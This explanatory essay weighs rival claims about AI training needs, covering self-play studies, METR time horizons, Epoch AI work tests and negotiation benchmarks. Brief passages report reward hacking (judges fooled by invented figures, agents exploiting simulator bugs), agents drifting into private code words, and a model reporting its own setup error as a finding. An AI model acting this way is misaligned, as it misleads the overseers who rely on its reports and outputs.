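Diplomacy is closer to office work because players have to talk. Seven players, each commanding a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta described Cicero, a system that plays the game, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

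Cicero had two main parts, a planner trained with RL and a language model. The planner inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages and chose moves accordingly. The language model then wrote messages to support the plan. Cicero needed both because self-play alone would not have taught the planner to bargain in English, and a language model that predicts what a player would typically write has no plan to advance.

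Meta built Cicero to win at Diplomacy, a game that mixes competition, cooperation and ordinary language. Cicero was the first strong result in a game of this kind, and it depended on human text as well as training in the game. Its success at Diplomacy is not evidence that it could handle other negotiations, such as one over a lease.

### Language models that play each other

By 2025, researchers had started training language models on games to build skills useful beyond the games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a model play both sides of three simple games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a two-player betting game with a three-card deck. All three are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, and RL makes the winner's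 text more likely and the loser's less likely.

In some games, such as noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage, so a first player's win is weaker evidence of skill. Liu and colleagues therefore keep separate running averages of the results for first and second players in each game, and subtract the relevant average from each reward. If first players average 0.3, a first player's win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Second players then average −0.3, so a second player's win counts as 1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a bare move, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

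The team then gave the models eight tests unrelated to the games, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
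| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A ten-point gain on mathematics and science from playing noughts and crosses and a three-card poker game is remarkable. Cheng and colleagues had already reported in *Self-Playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) that self-play at a single word game, Adversarial Taboo, improved language models' reasoning.

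In the table, the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already been through post-training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of what self-play taught the base models may therefore be what any post-training teaches, such as reasoning step by step and finishing with a clear answer. The team also tested the smaller Qwen model on six games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results fit this explanation. The base model won 18.7% of the time, the self-play model 59.5%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model 57.6%.

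The difficulty of the games also seems to have mattered little. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4, almost as far as training on all three games. To look for habits that might have carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with games strengthening general habits of reasoning, but they don't show that the habits came from the games, because the mathematics in a base model's training data also includes case-by-case reasoning.

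Liu and colleagues' best evidence for the benefit of an improving opponent is that training against a fixed Gemini model led to smaller gains on the reasoning tests. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, and the researchers think it learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses instead of learning to reason better. But a model that loses every game at the start has almost nothing to learn from, so Gemini may have been too strong at first. The experiment did not include a series of fixed opponents of rising strength, which would have kept the difficulty right without a rival that adapts.

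### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without an opponent, but still on increasingly difficult problems. The same model writes small programming problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. A computer runs each program to find the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds the last two numbers in a list, with the input 3, 5, 9. The computer runs it and gets 14. This can become three kinds of problem:

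- Given the program and the input, predict the output, 14.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

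The proposer receives a reward of 0.5 for a problem that the solver gets right half the time, and 0.875 for one that it gets right an eighth of the time. It receives nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver can solve only rarely, and it has to propose harder ones as the solver improves.

The researchers tested the models on coding and mathematics problems that people had written.

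| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model did better overall than similar models trained on thousands of human-chosen problems, which scored 48.6 at best. On Llama, however, ordinary RL with human-chosen problems did better, scoring 20.5. Gains also grew with the size of the Coder model, which suggests that the method depends on what the model has already learned. "Zero data" describes only the RL stage, since all of these models were first pretrained on large amounts of human text and code.

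Transfer from code to mathematics was strong. The 7-billion-weight Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on problems about programs. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other teams had trained on human-chosen coding problems. The comparison is partly unfair because four of the six started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same Coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained more than three times as much, but its final score of 39.1 is only slightly above that of the instruction-tuned model. As in SPIRAL, self-play brought a base model to roughly the level that ordinary post-training reaches.

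These scores were also based on one answer per problem. Yue and colleagues found that RL can raise such scores without adding any solutions that the base model couldn't reach in many attempts, so the gains alone don't show that self-play created new abilities.

### Debate without a second agent

A model that works alone may get some of the benefits of working with others. Evans and colleagues based their argument for a "society of thought" on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). That study compared two models trained with RL to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with instruction-tuned models from the same families.

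The researchers collected the models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, clashes between perspectives, and reconciliation. When the reasoning was of equal length, DeepSeek-R1's was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. Both features were more common on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own steps, while its counterpart went straight to a wrong answer.

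Gemini's ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's. Kim and colleagues also asked it to count the separate voices in each piece of reasoning and describe their personalities, but these results are less certain. They checked the method on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, and Gemini estimated the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check could not measure how often Gemini counts several voices in a monologue.

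To test whether the conversational style helps, the team strengthened it in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They added this pattern to the model's activity as it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Change to the surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
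|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern doubled the success rate, which shows that the pattern matters for this kind of puzzle but is weaker evidence that debate is the reason. A model that keeps writing "Oh!" or "Wait" also stops to check its work, and strengthening the pattern sharply increased checking. The team estimates that about a fifth of the improvement came through checking and similar habits. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less. It raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation.

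Evans and colleagues draw on the same study when they say that the conversational style emerges when RL rewards only correct answers. In those runs, small models first trained on reasoning written as a conversation improved faster, especially early on, than models first trained on monologues.

### Why self-play is hard outside games

All of these systems trained on tasks where a computer could score the result. Most work has no automatic score, and often, as in writing a lesson plan, there is no opponent to beat. A contract negotiation has two sides, but a good agreement can leave both better off, and its flaws may not show for years.

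In a two-player zero-sum game, the best strategy is one that no opponent can exploit, so a player that finds it through self-play is also safe against opponents it has never faced. This guarantee disappears when players can gain by cooperating. For example, two copies of a driving system that learn only from each other might both settle on driving on the left and never crash, but they would fail in France, where people drive on the right. Their training score would still be perfect, because it measures how well they drive with each other.

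Language can drift in the same way. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate supply contracts and share a reward for closing deals quickly. They might start using "kind regards" to signal a low price and "best wishes" to signal a high one. The code would work in training but mean nothing to a human supplier. SPIRAL's models showed a simpler form of this when they stopped writing out their reasoning, since a game's result doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the player's thinking. Developers can penalise a model for moving too far from ordinary language, but the model then depends on human text again.

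Progress is also hard to measure. Players can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and forget how to beat old opponents. SPIRAL's model beat the version of itself from 16 steps earlier in 51% to 52% of games throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the challenge increases as the player improves, but a player cycling through strategies could have the same record. Researchers can distinguish the two only with tests outside the game, such as the mathematics scores. DeepMind's pool of earlier agents is one remedy for forgetting. Stooke and colleagues saw no sign of forgetting when they played agents from different stages of training against each other at hide-and-seek.

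A judge, such as a second language model that picks the better of two reports, can substitute for a score, but it can be fooled. If it approved 70% of honest reports and 80% of polished reports with invented figures, RL would make invented figures more common with every update, and two competing writers would find this weakness sooner than one. Zhao and colleagues used a computer to check answers partly because learned judges can be fooled this way. They still had to exclude programs with random output, since the correct answer would change from run to run. The hide-and-seek agents also exploited their simulator. They could ride on boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and some hiders escaped by leaving the playing area.

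### How much compute self-play has used

Some of these difficulties might shrink with scale, but nobody has published a self-play run with a language model that used nearly as much compute as pretraining does. The older systems had no pretraining, so all of their compute went to self-play or multi-agent training.

| System | Training in games or on self-made tasks | Pretraining on text |
|---|---|---|
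| AlphaZero | 5,000 chips generating games, for roughly 9 hours in chess | None |
| Hide-and-seek, up to the fourth strategy | 31.7 billion moments of play, with 1.6 million weights | None |
| XLand | 200 billion steps for each final agent, on 8 chips | None |
| SPIRAL | 51,200 samples of play, on 8 chips | All of the base model's |

The early runs used very little compute compared with language-model pretraining. Reaching the fourth strategy in hide-and-seek took roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming each time step used as much compute per weight as a token does in pretraining. Chinchilla's pretraining used about two million times as much. The real figure for hide-and-seek is higher because the network processes every object and agent separately, but even if it were a hundred times higher, Chinchilla's pretraining would still have used about 20,000 times as much.

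At 10,000 tokens per sample, a generous guess, SPIRAL used about 500 million tokens of play. The K2 Team pretrained their largest model on 30,000 times as many. The very large RL runs of late 2026 show that developers will pay for RL on this scale, but Lambert's figures for them are RL totals that don't separate out any self-play. Shen and colleagues' joint scaling law doesn't cover self-play either, because their models solved fixed chess puzzles instead of playing an opponent. It is therefore unknown how much self-play would improve a language model with a hundred or a thousand times more compute.

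### What this means for the competition claim

The experiments support one part of the case for competition. An improving rival can keep a task at the right difficulty for hundreds of millions of games, and agents under that pressure find strategies their designers did not expect. Baker and colleagues, for example, had assumed that no new strategies would emerge once agents learned to lock away the ramps.

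These results give much less support to the claim that systems must train among adapting rivals. Skills transferred to human mathematics and science tests only when the player was a pretrained language model. Agents that learned from competition alone became expert within their own narrow environments, and the broadest of them, in XLand, depended heavily on a filter that chose suitable tasks. Absolute Zero achieved gains similar to SPIRAL's without an opponent. What these systems share is a supply of problems that stay just within reach, which can come from rivals or from a model that writes problems for itself.

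Defenders of the competition claim can fairly reply that nobody has tried the experiment it describes, in which many language-using agents pursue different goals in a rich world for as long as pretraining lasts. Simple games such as noughts and crosses are a poor substitute for an economy. The claim may therefore still be right, but this defense depends on what such an experiment might find. For now, self-play looks like a useful kind of RL for pretrained models, which is consistent with the two-stage claim as long as developers set the games and know how to score them.

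## What would tell the positions apart, and what measurements of work show

Much of the evidence on self-play comes from games, partly because games are easy to score. But the four claims concern jobs, and each suggests that AI should do well at some kinds of work and badly at others. The table gives one reasonable reading of these predictions. Defenders could dispute some entries, since the claims are about what will eventually be enough or necessary, with no dates attached.

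| What to test | Pretraining-only claim | Two-stage claim | Experience claim | Competition claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models given only prompts | Match finished products once loss is low enough | Find good answers sometimes, but unreliably | Stay close to what people have written | Stay close to what people have written |
| Work without checkable answers | Improves about as fast as checkable work | Improves later, through transfer | Lags until systems train on real outcomes | Lags where other people adapt |
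| Long projects | Get longer as loss falls | Get longer as RL tasks do | Stall where a job must be learned on site | Stall where rivals or partners change their plans |
| Negotiation and other social tasks | About as good as the skilled people in the text | Good where RL has scored similar conversations | Weak without live practice | Weak without training among adapting agents |
| Transfer from games to jobs | Adds little | Some, through general habits of reasoning | Large if the game resembles the world | Large, and larger when opponents adapt |

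Work without checkable answers is probably the most useful case for telling the positions apart. The pretraining-only claim gives little reason to expect models to lag on this work, because text covers judgement as well as arithmetic. The two-stage and experience claims both give reason to expect a lag, but they differ on whether it will close without training on real outcomes.

### Time horizons

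The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, which introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled people to do a task and takes their average successful time as the task's length. It then has a model attempt many such tasks and fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

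Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If β were 1, an illustrative value, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on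 the rest. An employer who learned which tasks the model reliably completes could use it for those.

The growth rate is better established than the 27-hour time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The human times are least certain for the newest tasks, because METR mostly estimated them instead of timing people.

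Equal multiples of human time also add unequal amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons exaggerates how much AI improved.

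Even with these corrections, the horizons are evidence against a strong version of the experience claim, because models that got most of their knowledge from predicting tokens now finish some day-long tasks about half the time. The same results provide much less evidence about learning on the job, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. It compares the models to a new hire or a freelancer with no background in the project, and Sutton thinks a system has to learn that background on the job. METR also warns that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a professional's normal day of work.

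### Work that a program cannot score

METR's November update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

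The models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". One would expect a lag followed by improvement if the two-stage claim is right, provided that Anthropic did not train the model on similar judgements. The evidence is thin, since there are few such tasks and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

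OpenAI's own records show a similar gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents did on real research tasks from employees. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model.

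The failures in inference code don't fit well with the idea that checkable work is easy and everything else is hard, because a program can test whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. The code is also part of a large private system with its own history and conventions, so a model's lack of background information may matter as much as a lack of training rewards.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these company records with extrapolations from METR's chart, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the underlying numbers.

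| Company | 80% horizon on the company's own work | Ratio of the METR-based estimate to this | Implied METR-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes, after adjustment | 33 | about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |

The gap is too large to explain by errors in timing people. Part of it may come from the comparison. Naam's METR-based figures are reconstructed from the models' scores on a general index, and employees may use a different standard from a test suite's to decide when a task is finished. Employees may also give agents the jobs they find tedious or confusing. But METR's own follow-up work also found a gap, with agents doing substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

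These results weaken the pretraining-only claim somewhat, because judgement has not improved as fast as coding as loss has fallen. A shortage of suitable RL tasks and a need to learn from real outcomes would both produce this gap, so the results cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Epoch AI's staff standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

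The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this does not put AI 65% of the way to doing the work, because models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

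The errors seldom came from gaps in knowledge. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

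Supporters of the experience claim can point to the pilot experiment, in which the model got a result from its own action and misread it. Supporters of the two-stage claim would answer that developers could build thousands of practice experiments with planted faults and reward the model for finding the faults. Mistakes like the crowded chart are harder to fix that way, because someone has to judge whether a reader would understand the chart.

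Models can improve rapidly while still failing every task they are tested on. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 97% | 54% |

Under these assumptions, a model would fail almost every task until shortly before it could do most of them. Real requirements are not independent, but Epoch AI has already seen a model become able to do one task. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

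GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but were 17 points apart on this work. So something in how the two companies train or run their models matters for office work but barely affects benchmark scores, and nobody outside the companies knows what it is.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two tests from 2025 show that the size of the job matters a great deal. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and counts a project as completed only if the finished work is acceptable. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent at the time of GPT-5 completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

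OpenAI's GDPval instead tests models on single pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan, from 44 occupations. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the professionals in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. In the same year, AI could often match professionals on one well-specified document but failed at nearly every complete project. Both sets of results are a year old and predate the models that Epoch AI tested, so the difference between the two tests is now more informative than either score.

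Both tests depend on a choice of what to measure. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The 11 fields make sense for comparing expensive models, but they are the wrong sample for judging broad task automation because they omit ordinary work that makes up much of what people are paid to do.

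Using a computer is another large part of office work, and AI had been slower to learn it than coding. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. This partly supports the two-stage claim, but RL also works best in settings like this test, which developers can reset and repeat.

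In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with other people, physical work and most whole jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### Workdays, shops and bargaining

Some newer tests add the people and interruptions that single tasks leave out. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to follow company rules and handle changing responsibilities over simulated nine-hour days. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

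A model that succeeds on 69.6% of days would complete a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time, if the days were independent. Few employers would accept that rate from someone working alone, though it might be good enough with a supervisor. Still, the best result is hard to reconcile with the view that fixed-weight models cannot handle a changing workplace at all. The simulated staff are a weak test of the competition claim unless they learn to exploit the model's habits, as real colleagues and customers can.

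In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered requests, but staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Later in 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, although staff could still push them into bad deals.

Supporters of the competition claim expect this sort of weakness, since people kept trying new approaches until one worked. But developers had trained the model to be helpful, which also makes it prone to giving discounts. Better tools and newer models reduced the losses, and no one outside Anthropic knows of any training against scheming customers.

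*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of bargaining, in which AI agents following instructions written by people met one another in more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents told to be warm did better overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value. Instructions alone changed the results considerably, so the models already had a range of bargaining styles that a prompt could bring out. This fits the inheritance argument, since people have written a great deal about how to bargain. The tournament did not show how the agents would do against an experienced human negotiator with months to study them.

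### Persuasion and forecasting

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On a simple reading of the competition claim, a system that had never competed with other agents for position should not be able to surpass skilled people at a social ability like persuasion.

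Whether the result counts against the claim depends on how the models were trained, which the companies have not fully disclosed. Ordinary post-training uses human ratings, but these are fixed by the time the model learns from them, so nobody adapts to the model. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), is more informative because the researchers did some of the training themselves. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than making the model larger did. Neither method required a population of rivals, and the results favour the two-stage claim over the pretraining-only claim for persuasion.

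Persuasion is still easier than most bargaining. A voter or donor in a single conversation gains nothing by finding the system's weaknesses, while a buyer's lawyer benefits from finding them and may have a year to look. The studies are therefore good evidence that social skill can come from text and predefined rewards, but weak evidence of how a system would perform against a determined opponent.

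Forecasting tests judgement about open-ended events. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

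That is a fast improvement on questions that had no answer key when they were asked. But forecasts can be checked later, and developers can give a model old questions with only the news from before the answer was known, then reward accurate probabilities. Success at forecasting therefore shows that the two-stage method can train models for some work that looks uncheckable, if somebody waits for the result or uses past cases, but not that models can learn judgement without a score. Choosing a research direction also has outcomes, but they take longer to appear, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced.

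Forecasting by language models also counts against Sutton's objection that they cannot predict what will happen, though a model with fixed weights still learns nothing when its forecast is wrong.

### Why these results separate the claims poorly

Every leading system is trained on a mix of objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as the product of large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment. A high score for such a model shows only that the combination worked. Even the loss curves, which measure pretraining alone, come from models whose training text may include output from earlier RL-trained models.

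Most of the details that would help tell the positions apart are secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not settle the question.

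Low use in the economy is not good evidence of low ability either, because employers also care about cost and trust. The same model can be worth its price for some kinds of work but not others. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, while Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as 23,000 dollars a day on coding agents.

In a survey of workers by Epoch AI, people kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits. They made more extensive revisions to 27% and largely reworked or redid 5%. Epoch AI sees tasks moving between people and AI, with little sign of whole jobs disappearing. A company may keep a person in charge because the model makes mistakes, and only this reason bears on the choice of training objective. It may also do so because the law requires someone to sign, or because it hasn't reorganised its work yet.

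The claims of necessity are also hard to test because companies can add training among adapting agents without announcing it. If a system did most jobs, outsiders could not tell whether it had refuted the competition claim or had received such training. A product's failure at negotiation would not confirm the claim either, because the product might have been trained to be agreeable.

### A worked update

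The present pattern should only slightly change the view of someone who is undecided, as a small calculation shows. The calculation assumes that exactly one of three possibilities is true: pretraining is enough, pretraining is not enough but adding RL on set tasks is, or something more is needed, such as experience on the job or competition. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

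The evidence is that AI improves quickly on checkable work, while work that needs judgement remains below the human standard but is getting better. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each possibility:

P(possibility | evidence) = P(possibility) · P(evidence | possibility) / P(evidence)

| Possibility | Before | Chance of this evidence if true | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining is enough | 15% | 20% | 0.030 | 6% |
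| RL on set tasks must be added | 45% | 50% | 0.225 | 45% |
| Something more is needed | 40% | 60% | 0.240 | 48% |

The sum of the products, 0.495, is P(evidence). With these numbers, the evidence counts clearly against the idea that pretraining is enough and barely changes the balance between the other two positions. Someone who thought a lag on judgement tasks was equally likely under all three would not update, so the argument is about the values in the third column.

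Updating separately on the METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI results would be a mistake, because all three organizations measured similar models and may have found the same lag. Counting that lag three times would cut the probability of the first possibility to under 1% and raise that of the last to about 60%.

Models might reach the human standard on most judgement tasks within a year, and their developers might be able to show that RL never used such tasks. If this result has a 50% chance under each of the first two possibilities and a 10% chance under the last, the probabilities in the final column become 10%, 74% and 16%. This one result would separate the last two possibilities more than everything measured so far, mostly because the training would be known.

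### Equal compute, different objectives

The most direct experiment would give several models the same total compute and the same human-written text, but divide the compute differently. One model would get only pretraining and light tuning. Another would get less pretraining and a lot of RL on set tasks. A third would use most of its compute to act and learn from the results. Researchers would then test all the models on jobs that none had trained on, with the same tools and the same reasoning time.

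The pretraining-only model would supply data for the row of the prediction table that has the least, since outsiders have no results that judge a current base model by the standard applied to staff work. Its training text would have to predate capable language models or exclude their writing, so that it could not pick up skills those models learned through RL. The team would also need to repeat the comparison at several budgets, because an objective that looks inefficient on a small budget might outperform the others on a large one.

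Parts of this experiment have been done. Shen and colleagues divided fixed budgets between pretraining and RL in chess, and several teams have compared next-token with multi-token training on small models. But chess puzzles and star graphs are very different from paid work, and nobody has published a comparison of this kind at the scale of a commercial model.

### One base model, with and without rivals

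A fair test of the competition claim would train three copies of one base model with the same amount of RL. The first would solve set tasks alone, filtered to stay at the right difficulty. The second would face a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength, and the third would face opponents that learn alongside it. If only the third improved on unseen jobs, the opponents' adaptation would be the likely reason. If all three improved equally, competition would be just one way to supply problems of the right difficulty.

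SPIRAL comes closest, but its fixed opponent did not get stronger and its tests were exam questions. Ordinary evaluations are also starting to include games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is quick progress at a game, but without a record of what the models practised, it is not evidence about transfer to jobs.

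The test jobs should include repeated negotiations with people paid to find the system's weaknesses. A single round would mostly measure persuasion, which AI already does well. Comparing the first round with the tenth would show whether opponents can learn to exploit the system, and whether training against adapting agents protects it.

Such a test needs many more jobs than current studies use. To detect a difference d between two success rates near p, a common rule of thumb for the number of tasks each model must attempt is

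n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two models with success rates around 50% takes about 1,600 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number, but Epoch AI's 11 tasks could reveal only a very large difference. Expert grading is expensive, which may be why researchers keep using exam questions.

### Old text and later discoveries

The last experiment would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it for something discovered afterwards. Text from before 1914, for example, could cover special relativity and the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but not general relativity, which explained the drift in 1915. Researchers could ask the model for a theory that accounts for the drift, then check whether the theory also correctly predicts how much the sun bends starlight.

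Different versions of the model would test different claims. If the base model found the theory from a prompt, Millidge's ceiling would be much higher than he expects. If the model succeeded only after RL on problems solved before 1913, that would favour the two-stage claim. Success only when the model could choose its own observations would support the case for experience, and success only when several models argued and competed would support the case for competition.

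The main danger is that later knowledge leaks into the test. A preface added later to an old book could reveal the answer, and so could the wording of the question, because a physicist today knows which facts turned out to matter. Asking for many discoveries, including some that proved false, would make lucky guesses and hints easier to spot.

Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025), in *History LLMs*, built models of this kind with 4 billion weights, trained on text ending at dates from 1913 to 1946. They built them to study how people in the past thought, not to test discovery. They trained each model on 80 billion tokens, while the K2 Team pretrained its largest model on almost 200 times as many. Such a small model's failure to find general relativity would be unsurprising under any of the four claims. Much more text from before 1913 may not exist in digital form, so a larger test might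 have to use a recent cutoff date and discoveries made since then.
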